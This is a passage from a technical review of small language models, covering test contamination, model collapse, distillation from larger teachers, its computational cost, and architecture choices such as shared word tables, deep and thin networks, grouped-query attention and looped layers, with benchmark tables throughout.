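| Similar to an exercise | 71 | 81.7 | 74.6 | 57.7 |
| Not similar | 93 | 26.9 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| All | 164 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 41.5 |

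The original phi-1 solved 15 more test problems than StarCoder overall. It solved 17 more of the problems that were similar to its training exercises and two fewer of the others. After the researchers removed 354,000 exercises, including some only vaguely similar to the test problems, the retrained model solved 45.1% of the problems. Its lead over StarCoder shrank to six problems, a margin that could be due to chance.

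Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't explain phi-1's performance. The results partly support this, because phi-1 kept its overall score when retrained without the exercises closest to the test problems. Test problems similar to the exercises were also easier for StarCoder, which had never trained on those exercises, so they may just be common programming tasks. But the results don't support the claim that phi-1 is better than StarCoder at programming in general.

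Another test supports the same conclusion. A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the exercises, and GPT-4 graded the solutions. Phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. A one-point difference on 50 problems is a tie, although the paper describes phi-1's score as significantly higher. A tie with a model twelve times as large would still be a strong result, and is probably the fairest summary of what phi-1 achieved on simple Python tasks.

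Phi-4's developers ran a stronger test, using the November 2024 AMC contests, mathematics competitions for American students held after they had collected all the training data. They scored the model only after making all their training choices. Phi-4 averaged higher than much larger models, including some closed ones, so its strength in competition mathematics can't come from having seen the questions. However, the contests don't test the other skills in its published results.

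Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that standard checks for copied wording miss rephrased questions, which leaves some doubt about how well phi-4 generalises. They wrote their own test with original questions, and phi-4 scored 56.2, ahead of the similar-sized Qwen model's 49.8 but behind GPT-4o's 72.4. However, they also used this test to guide phi-4's development, so it isn't independent evidence. The Decoder points out that earlier phi models did very well on published tests but were less practical in actual use.

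More recent datasets show low rates of copying. Niklaus and colleagues found 735 documents per billion tokens that overlapped with test questions in their rewritten text, compared with 841 in the original web pages. Tao and colleagues flagged only about 0.07% of the tokens in their textbooks and removed the books containing them. But both checks look for matching sequences of words, so a reworded test question could pass and still reveal the answer.

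### Model collapse

Another concern is that models trained on other models' output will gradually get worse. Kang and colleagues credit Shumailov and colleagues with formalising this idea, called model collapse, in 2023.

When models are trained on text written by other models, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose the name Zebedee appears in one story in a thousand, and a model learns this frequency exactly and then writes 1,000 new stories. There is a 37% chance that none of them includes the name. If none does, a second model trained only on those stories would never learn it, and neither would any model trained on the second model's output. Other rare words are lost in the same way, so the text becomes more uniform with each round.

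The usual reply is that developers can keep including human-written text. If every round of training includes the original stories, Zebedee can't disappear. Niklaus and colleagues found that mixing in web pages improved abilities that synthetic text alone didn't teach well, especially the common-sense judgements in tests such as HellaSwag. Adding web pages to synthetic tutorials raised the average score from 12.3 to 14.3.

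Dohmatob and colleagues disagree that mixing synthetic text with real text is enough to prevent collapse. In a 2024 experiment with a 124-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, they found that even 1% synthetic text could cause it. Kang and colleagues ran much larger experiments and found no such effect for rewritten pages. Models trained on mixtures that included these pages reached a lower loss than models trained on web text alone, and the fitted scaling laws predicted that this advantage would remain with more data and larger models.

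Generated textbooks raised the loss in ways that Kang and colleagues consider consistent with model collapse, particularly with small amounts of data. A simpler explanation is that textbooks differ from the varied writing on which the researchers measured loss, so a model trained only on human-written textbooks might also predict that writing poorly. A mixture containing one-third generated textbooks still beat web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

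All of these pretraining experiments involve one round, in which an existing model writes text and a new model learns from it. That is the usual situation for a developer making a small model today. The experiments don't test what happens over many rounds, when the model writing the text has learned mostly from synthetic text. Keeping a collection of human writing would guard against the loss of rare words in that case, but only for the words and facts it contains, and newer facts would have to come from another source.

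## Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a small model (the student) is trained on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), such as synthetic textbooks. The student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, or from the teacher's grading of text the student wrote. Distillation can teach a small model skills it would be slow to learn from ordinary text, but someone has to train and run the teacher.

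### What the teacher's probabilities add

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the method for networks that recognise handwriting and speech. Like a language model, such a network gives each possible answer a score z and turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

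Suppose a training text reads "She poured the tea into a cup", and the model has to predict the last word from three candidates. The table shows a teacher's score and probability for each candidate.

| Word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 0.730 | 0.604 |
| mug | 3 | 0.268 | 0.366 |
| piano | −2 | 0.002 | 0.030 |

Suppose two students both give "cup" a probability of 0.6. One gives "mug" 0.3 and "piano" 0.1, and the other mistakenly swaps those two probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the fact that the next word was "cup", so both students have the same loss, −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Measured against the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1, the first student's loss is 0.70 and the second's is 0.99.

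The two kinds of training can even change a student's probabilities in opposite directions. Ordinary training on this sentence would lower the second student's probability for "mug", because the word in the text is "cup", while distillation would raise it from 0.1 towards 0.27. With ordinary training, the student would eventually learn that people pour tea into mugs, but only from other sentences, so a student learns more from each sentence through distillation.

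Hinton and colleagues combined the two kinds of training in one loss:

L = (1 − λ) · [−ln q(correct)] + λ · T² · [−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ]

The first part is the ordinary loss at a temperature of 1. In the second part, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The weight λ balances the two parts, and T² offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight on the ordinary loss. For language models, *Distillation Scaling Laws* reports that leaving out the ordinary loss made no significant difference, and that a temperature of 1 worked best.

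On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The comparison somewhat favors distillation, because the large network's training included techniques to improve accuracy on new images, and the smaller network's ordinary training included none.

In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one parameter that had made the student too reluctant to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They chose the adjustment using the test itself, but the student could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits.

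### Three ways to use a teacher

A student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities on any text, including ordinary web pages. Processing each training token takes the teacher about two operations per teacher parameter, while training the student takes six per student parameter. A teacher three times the student's size therefore doubles the computation. With a student of 3 billion parameters and a teacher of 70 billion, each token takes 18 billion operations for the student and 140 billion for the teacher. Developers can store the probabilities and reuse them, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a trillion training tokens would fill 100 petabytes. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens takes less space. Matching probabilities corrects a student's errors in predicting existing text, but it requires the teacher's probabilities,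 which developers of closed models usually don't provide.

Training on text that the teacher wrote needs no such access. Developers can discard wrong answers and use the rest for any number of students, but a large model has to write the text, which is slower than reading it. Teacher-written text is good for correcting a student's approach to a problem, because it shows complete solutions. It is less useful for teaching recovery from mistakes, because it contains few of the mistakes the student will make. If each token the student writes has a 1% chance of leading to a situation the teacher's text doesn't cover, 87% of its 200-token answers will reach one.

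In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. If the student writes "8 × 7 = 54", the teacher gives "54" a low probability, and training corrects that step. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) describes this as learning from "self-generated mistakes". Writing text is slower than scoring it, so it helps that the small model does the writing. However, the student changes as it learns, so the teacher has to keep scoring new text. The method also seems likely to work poorly if the student's text is so bad that no continuation makes sense. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where the method helps and where it hurts.

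A compromise is to have the teacher write examples that target the student's weaknesses. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) had student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer a set of questions, picked the 1,000 questions whose answers the student was least certain about, and asked a teacher model for similar questions with solutions. They retrained the student on these and repeated the process. For the same amount of generated text, this worked better than producing it all in advance. Selecting questions by the student's uncertainty also worked at least as well as having a large model judge its answers, and took much less computation.

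### When distillation beats ordinary training

Researchers at Apple and Oxford measured how much a teacher helps during pretraining, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives a formula for the student's loss, which in outline is:

L_student = L_teacher + g · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the student's number of parameters, D is its number of training tokens, and A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The factor g grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder for the student to match. As the teacher improves, the student improves at first because the lower teacher loss outweighs the growth in g, but beyond some point the growth in g is the larger effect and the student gets worse.

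This "capacity gap" can arise even with a small teacher if it was trained on a great deal of text, because the teacher's size and training data matter in the formula only through its loss. One possible reason for the gap is that a strong teacher's predictions depend on clues the student can't use. For example, the teacher might confidently predict the culprit's name at the end of a detective story because of a detail several pages earlier, but for a student that can't connect the two, that prediction is effectively arbitrary.

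Distillation produced a lower loss than ordinary training only when the student's training was short enough. With enough text, ordinary training matched distillation and usually reached a lower loss, because the student learned directly from human writing rather than from a teacher's approximation of it. Smaller students reached this point with less text. Many small models now train on thousands of tokens per parameter, so some may train on too much text for a teacher to lower their pretraining loss.

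The teacher also needs to exist already or have other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, spending the same total computation on the student alone always gives a lower loss. These results are for loss on ordinary English web text, so they don't show whether a teacher helps with a particular task.

### Pruning, then distilling

A student can start as a cut-down copy of its teacher instead of from random parameters. NVIDIA made its Minitron models this way, as described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024). The researchers started with Nemotron-4 15B, which had been trained on 8 trillion tokens. They ran it on 1,024 samples of general text to see which neurons, attention heads and embedding channels were most active, and removed the least active. They tried several network shapes, trained each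 for 1.8 billion tokens, and continued training the best. The final models, with about 8 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 94 billion tokens.

The table compares the larger Minitron with its teacher and with NVIDIA's previous 8-billion-parameter model, which the company had trained from scratch.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
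| Nemotron-4 15B (teacher) | 8 trillion | 66.6 | 48.5 | 35.4 | 58.8 |
| Minitron 8B | 94 billion | 63.8 | 51.3 | 31.6 | 52.6 |
| Nemotron-3 8B | 3.8 trillion | 54.7 | 24.0 | 20.7 | 52.8 |

Minitron did much better than Nemotron-3 on three of the four tests with a fortieth of the training text. Nemotron-3 belongs to an earlier generation, so some of the difference may come from better data. In a shorter experiment that controlled for this, a pruned 8-billion-parameter model had a loss of about 2.05 after 1.8 billion tokens of distillation, compared with 3.95 for one that started from random parameters. The inherited parameters gave the pruned model a large early advantage, but the experiment doesn't show how long it would last.

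Removing parts of each layer worked better than removing whole layers, both for Nemotron and for the Llama 3.1 8B model that NVIDIA cut in half in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024). This fits Shrestha and colleagues' finding that removing layers damaged arithmetic. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the same recipe to a Polish model and trains the student only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the word that came next in the text.

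### Passing on reasoning

Since 2025, much of the interest in distillation has been in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model R1 to do this largely by reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples produced with R1, but did not apply reinforcement learning to these smaller models. The percentages in the table come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the tests cover competition mathematics (AIME and MATH-500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

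| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but was far behind it in science and programming. GPT-4o is a general model that doesn't write long reasoning.

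To test whether the teacher was necessary, DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model in the fifth row with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. It still did worse than the distilled model on every test. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce good answers that a model already produces sometimes. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they receive the same reward and there is no better attempt to reinforce, whereas a teacher can show the student a solution it would never have found.

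DeepSeek's early attempts with still smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, produced no meaningful gains on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. But size wasn't the only obstacle, since Qwen2-Math-7B, also with 7 billion parameters but already specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) similarly argue, from work with models of 70 to 410 million parameters, that success depends on a fluent starting model and an informative reward rather than on the number of parameters. However, their tasks were continuing stories, news and encyclopedia articles, which demand much less reasoning than AIME.

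Distillation and reinforcement learning work well in sequence. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA adapter on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, or from 7 of 30 problems to 13. Training and evaluating the best version cost $9, and all the experiments together cost $526.

### Small students and long solutions

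Very small models don't always benefit from a teacher's long solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set of solutions came from a reasoning model and contained long passages of checking and reconsidering, while the other set, from an ordinary model, was short. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

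| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama students showed the same pattern, with the change occurring between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen student scored higher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter teacher (20.4) than with solutions from a 72-billion-parameter one (16.9). Mixing one part long solutions with four parts short ones raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone.

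Li and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the students' limited capacity, but some of their results suggest that what the students had already learned also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less difficulty with long solutions than a general model of the same size. The number of training examples may matter too, since DeepSeek used over 100 times as many and its 1.5-billion-parameter student did learn from them. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), later studies also found that small students get sharply worse after training on even a small amount of long reasoning, and that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher.

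The VibeThinker models show that the difficulty isn't a fixed limit. The Chinese company Sina Weibo presented a 1.5-billion-parameter version in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) and a 3-billion-parameter one in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *VibeThinker-3B* how they built the larger model from a Qwen coding model.

The researchers had strong teacher models write several solutions to each problem, and removed those with wrong answers or failing code. The student model first trained on all the remaining solutions, then only on hard problems with solutions of at least 5,000 tokens. During this stage, the researchers kept the versions of the student that solved the most problems when given several attempts, even if other versions did better on a single attempt, because more varied solutions give reinforcement learning more good answers to reinforce.

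Xu and colleagues next trained the student with reinforcement learning, first on mathematics, then code, then science. They gave the most weight to problems that the model solved about half the time, where comparing right and wrong answers is most informative. They then collected correct solutions from the student's earlier versions at each stage and trained a single model on them. A last round of reinforcement learning made it better at following instructions.

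The table compares the result with those of another small model and two much larger ones from the preceding months. The scores for the other models come from published reports and leaderboards, so test conditions may differ.

| Model | AIME 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 84.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 |
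| DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion) | 94.2 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7 | 83.1 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

VibeThinker-3B came close to a model over 200 times its size in mathematics and programming, but not on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions require more knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because reasoning compresses into few parameters while broad knowledge doesn't. But Qwen3.5-4B, with only slightly more parameters, scored six points higher than VibeThinker on GPQA Diamond, so VibeThinker's weakness there must come partly from its training.

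Contamination is unlikely to explain the programming results, because the problems came from LeetCode contests held in the weeks before the report came out. Of VibeThinker-3B's 128 submissions, 123 passed, compared with 122 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The test had only 32 different problems, each attempted four times, and several models scored near the maximum, so it can't reliably rank the best ones. All of these tasks also have answers that a program can check, which this kind of training needs.

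### More tokens in place of parameters

Small reasoning models partly make up for having fewer parameters by writing more. A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so a model that has to give 47 × 36 immediately must do the whole multiplication in one pass through its layers. If it first writes that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, each step is simpler, and it can refer back to those results when it adds them. A longer solution also lets the model check a result or try another method.

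Reasoning at length can improve a model's answers without adding parameters. DeepSeek's R1 and V3, its ordinary chat model, began as the same pretrained model, but R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and V3 scored 39.2%. On a larger set of competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%. Having GPT-4o answer each problem 16 times and taking the most common answer used more tokens than R1 did, but barely improved its score. Within one long solution, a model can return to an earlier step and correct it, which it can't do across separate attempts.

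The extra tokens can offset the computation saved by using a smaller model. A 3-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens needs about 60 trillion operations, the same as a 30-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000. Longer answers also require more computation for attention and more memory for the KV cache. On a phone that generates 20 tokens a second, the user has to wait over eight minutes for 10,000 tokens.

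Developers can train models to give shorter answers. For VibeThinker-3B, Xu and colleagues raised the reward for short correct answers by up to 0.2 and lowered it for long ones by up to 0.2. If a model solves a problem once in 5,000 tokens and once in 10,000, the rewards become 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong answers still get zero, so a short wrong answer never earns more than a long correct one.

They also tested the opposite approach, spending far more tokens on each problem. The model wrote 32 solutions, listed five key claims from each, and tried to confirm or refute them. A solution's weight in the final vote was the share of its claims that passed this check, raised to the fifth power, so a single refuted claim cut the weight from 1 to 0.33. This raised the score on AIME 2026 from 94.3% to 97.1%. Just writing the 32 solutions, before checking any claims, takes as much computation as one solution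 of the same length from a 96-billion-parameter model. On GPQA Diamond the score rose only from 70.2% to 72.9%, still far below the larger models, as one would expect if the model lacked some of the facts.

### Style or ability

The best-known objection to distillation is that student models learn to sound like their teachers without becoming as capable. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, problem-solving and programming, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

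Training had mostly changed the style of the answers. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original Llama model used one too 13% of the time, and the trained model 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss the errors in such confident, well-organised answers.

The same experiments also produced a more encouraging result. Besides the general conversations, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The table shows scores on that test.

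| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted examples closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Six thousand examples can't contain many of the facts in the test, so the examples probably taught the models to use facts they had already stored. This fits the view of Gudibande and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly helps a model extract knowledge it already has. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that training a model to state facts it hasn't learned may teach it to guess.

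Later reasoning models show that students can learn more than a style. AIME grades only the final answer, so a model can't raise its score by sounding confident. The successful students learned from large amounts of checked data on the kinds of problem in the tests, so their results don't refute the earlier findings. These students still lagged on tests that need broad knowledge, where the objection remains strongest.

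The distinction between style and ability is also less clear for reasoning. Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which they describe as a change in speaking style. But a model that writes "wait" and then rechecks its work may get more problems right, so the change in style can also be a change in method. Rechecking helps only if the model has the knowledge to find its mistakes, which may be why the mathematics specialist learned more easily from long solutions.

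### Counting the teacher's cost

A distilled model takes little computation to train only if its teacher already exists. Training Minitron 8B on 94 billion tokens took about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, and running the teacher on the same text took another 2.9 × 10²¹. Together that is about a twenty-fifth of the 1.9 × 10²³ operations needed to train Nemotron-3 8B from scratch. But training the teacher took about 7.5 × 10²³ operations. If NVIDIA had trained it only to produce Minitron 8B, the total computation would have been four times that needed for Nemotron-3 8B.

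Sharing a teacher among several models changes how much computation distillation saves. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that pruning and distillation cut the computation needed to train a family of models with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters by a factor of 1.8, compared with training all three from scratch. The saving can't be much larger, because the largest model accounts for more than half of the computation when all three are trained from scratch. The estimate also depends on NVIDIA wanting the 15-billion-parameter model anyway.

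Headline costs for small reasoning models usually leave out the earlier work the models depend on. The $9 for the best Tina model, for example, doesn't include Alibaba's pretraining of the student, DeepSeek's training of R1, or generating 800,000 examples. A firm that downloads an open student model doesn't pay for any of this, but it can distil a new skill only if a capable enough teacher already exists.

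## Architecture choices for small models

A developer can also get more out of a small model by arranging its parameters differently. The input and output word tables are an obvious place to start, because they take up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. *MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that they hold 0.7% of the parameters in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 3.7% in a 7-billion-parameter one, and over 20% in a model with 125 million.

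### The cost of a vocabulary

The model that Yin Li trained on a single chip has 30 layers of width 576, which hold 106 million parameters. Each word table adds 576 parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The table shows how the total depends on the vocabulary size and on whether the model uses the same word table for input and output.

| Vocabulary | Word tables | Parameters in tables | Total | Share in tables |
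|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | one, shared | 29 million | 135 million | 21% |
| 50,000 | two | 58 million | 164 million | 35% |
| 250,000 | one, shared | 144 million | 250 million | 58% |
| 250,000 | two | 288 million | 394 million | 73% |

At this width, a single table for 250,000 tokens is already too big for a model of 130 million parameters. To use that vocabulary, a developer would have to make the model much narrower. At a width of 256, a shared table takes 64 million parameters and leaves 66 million for the layers. Large vocabularies help models that handle many languages, because they split words into fewer pieces, but an English-only specialist has little use for one.

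In a 30-layer model with 135 million parameters, Liu and colleagues at Meta replaced the separate input and output embedding tables with one shared table. This removed 16 million parameters and lowered the average score on eight common-sense tests from 44.8 to 44.6. Adding two layers then raised the score to 45.0, and the model was still 10 million parameters smaller than the original.

Sharing one table between the input and output saves memory but no computation. Looking up a token in the table takes almost no work, but the output step multiplies the final list of numbers by every row. At a width of 576, the output step takes 58 million operations per token for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 288 million for 250,000. All 30 layers together take about 212 million.

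### Deep and thin networks

Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's shape mattered little at a fixed number of parameters, but Liu and colleagues concluded that it does matter for small models. They trained 19 models of about 125 or 350 million parameters with different depths and widths, and the deeper, thinner ones usually did better. The table shows four of the smaller models. Its fourth column gives the number of parameters without the word tables.

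| Layers | Width | Total parameters | Parameters in layers | Common sense | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,280 | 163 million | 81 million | 43.3 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 768 | 134 million | 85 million | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 512 | 135 million | 102 million | 44.8 | 6.2 |
| 62 | 384 | 134 million | 110 million | 44.7 | 6.0 |

Part of this advantage comes from the word tables. A thinner model has smaller tables, so at the same total size it has more parameters left for its layers. The 30-layer model has 20% more parameters in its layers than the 12-layer one. Kaplan and colleagues left the tables out of their counts, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also measured loss instead of test scores.

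The tables probably don't explain all of the difference. Among the larger models, one with 32 layers has only 6% more parameters in its layers than one with 15, but it scored 49.8 against 48.7 on common sense and 12.6 against 10.7 on TriviaQA. Adding layers beyond about 30 brought no gain at either size.

Later small models have adopted the deep, thin shape, but adopting it doesn't test whether it works better. Yin Li's model has the same depth, width and number of attention heads as the 125-million-parameter MobileLLM, and its higher parameter count comes from a larger vocabulary. Li did not train a shallower version for comparison. The evidence for preferring depth therefore still comes mainly from the original 19 models.

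Depth also slows inference and increases memory use, because layers have to run one after another and each stores its own keys and values for every token. Without other changes, the 30-layer model in the table needs a KV cache 67% larger than the 12-layer one.

### Sharing keys and values

Grouped-query attention reduces the size of the key-value cache. Attention usually has several "heads", each of which searches the earlier text with its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The 125-million-parameter MobileLLM has nine query heads but only three key-value heads.

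The model's key-value cache takes 184 MB for 8,000 tokens at 16 bits per number. With nine key-value heads it would take 553 MB, about nine times the size of the model's weights at 4 bits. On a phone, a small model's cache can therefore take more memory than its weights.

Sharing keys and values also makes the matrices that compute them smaller. In a 15-layer model with 16 query heads, reducing the key-value heads from 16 to 4 removed almost 10% of the parameters and lowered the average score from 49.6 to 49.4. Reducing them to one lowered the score to 47.9. Liu and colleagues used the parameters saved by this sharing to make MobileLLM wider.

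### Using a layer twice

Running the same layers more than once also makes a network deeper without adding parameters. Liu and colleagues ran each layer twice in a row, which adds little time on a phone. When a phone generates text, it spends much of its time moving weights from main memory to the processor, whose own fast memory holds only about 20 MB. One MobileLLM layer takes 7 MB at 16 bits per parameter, so it can stay there for the second pass. On an iPhone 13, running the 30 layers twice raised the time per step from 15.6 to 16.0 milliseconds, while a model with 60 different layers took 29.0 milliseconds.

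The next table shows average scores on the common-sense tests as Liu and colleagues added their design changes one at a time. Each model was trained on 250 billion tokens.

| Design | About 125 million parameters | About 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 42.6 | 47.4 |
| Gated feed-forward part | 43.9 | 48.7 |
| Deeper and thinner | 44.8 | 49.8 |
| One shared word table | 44.6 | 49.2 |
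| Grouped-query attention, greater width | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Each layer run twice | 46.1 | 51.0 |

Sharing the word table made both models about 10% smaller, so Liu and colleagues kept it despite the lower scores. When they trained the models on a trillion tokens, the gain from running layers twice shrank to 0.7 and 0.8 points. Running them more than twice added little.

All these differences are small. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu reports that changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data can move a score by 2 to 4 points in models with 1.3 billion parameters. An average over eight tests should vary less than a single score, and the changes had similar effects at both sizes, but the difference made by any single step in the table could still be due to chance.

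### Looped language models

Looped language models take reuse further by running a whole stack of layers several times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented two such models, called Ouro, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and runs them four times, so each token passes through 96 layers. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters in 48 layers, also run four times.

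Here are some of their scores before reasoning training, with those of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the same stage:

| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.5 | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 53.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 70.3 | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 25.8 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
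| HumanEval (Python) | 66.5 | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping makes parameters two to three times as efficient, but the comparison can't establish that because the models were trained on different data. Ouro's last stage of pretraining included many questions with worked solutions, which may account for much of its lead on MATH-500. But Ouro was trained on only 7.7 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Even with every loop counted, training the smaller Ouro took less than half as much computation as training Qwen3 4B.

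Looping saves memory but not computation. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model does about as much work per token as an ordinary model with 5 or 6 billion parameters. To reduce this work, Ouro has an "exit gate", a small added part that estimates after each loop whether to stop. With an average of 2.5 loops, the model scored about 66% on MMLU, close to its score with all four loops.

Each loop also produces its own keys and values, which would make the KV cache four times as large. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the last loop's cache while generating an answer barely changed the model's GSM8K score and lowered its MATH-500 score by two points. Keeping only the first loop's cache cut the GSM8K score from 78.9 to 18.7.

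Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made a fairer comparison by training all their models on the same data. Their models looped only the middle layers, and every model ran 20 layers in total, so a model with more loops had fewer different layers. They fitted this formula to 116 training runs:

L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ · N_loop)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_loop is the number in the looped layers, and r is the number of loops. φ measures how much the extra loops help, and the other letters mean the same as in the Chinchilla formula. If φ were 1, running a layer four times would be as good as having four different layers, and if it were 0, the extra runs would add nothing.

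The fitted exponent was 0.46, so running one layer four times is equivalent to having 4^0.46, or about 1.9, different layers. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. Looping is therefore worthwhile only when memory, rather than computation, is the limit.

The value of φ depends on the design. Carrying two parallel lists of numbers instead of one between loops raised it to 0.65. A common shortcut, adjusting the parameters using only the last few loops, lowered φ to 0.38. The shortcut still improved the loss for a given amount of training computation, because it freed computation for more text.

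### Whether looping adds skill or knowledge

Zhu and colleagues tested how well networks store facts by using invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done. They trained networks of 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 people, showing each one 1,000 times. Looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping didn't raise the limit on stored facts.

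It did help networks use what they had learned. In another test, networks had to work out nested expressions such as (a × b) + c, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing any intermediate steps. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions at three levels of difficulty.

| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
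| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 12 different layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

A network with 12 different layers could hold four copies of the three looped layers and give exactly the same answers, so the result in the last row can't be due to a lack of capacity. Training didn't find that solution. Looping seems to make a repeated procedure easier to learn, since the network has to learn it only once.

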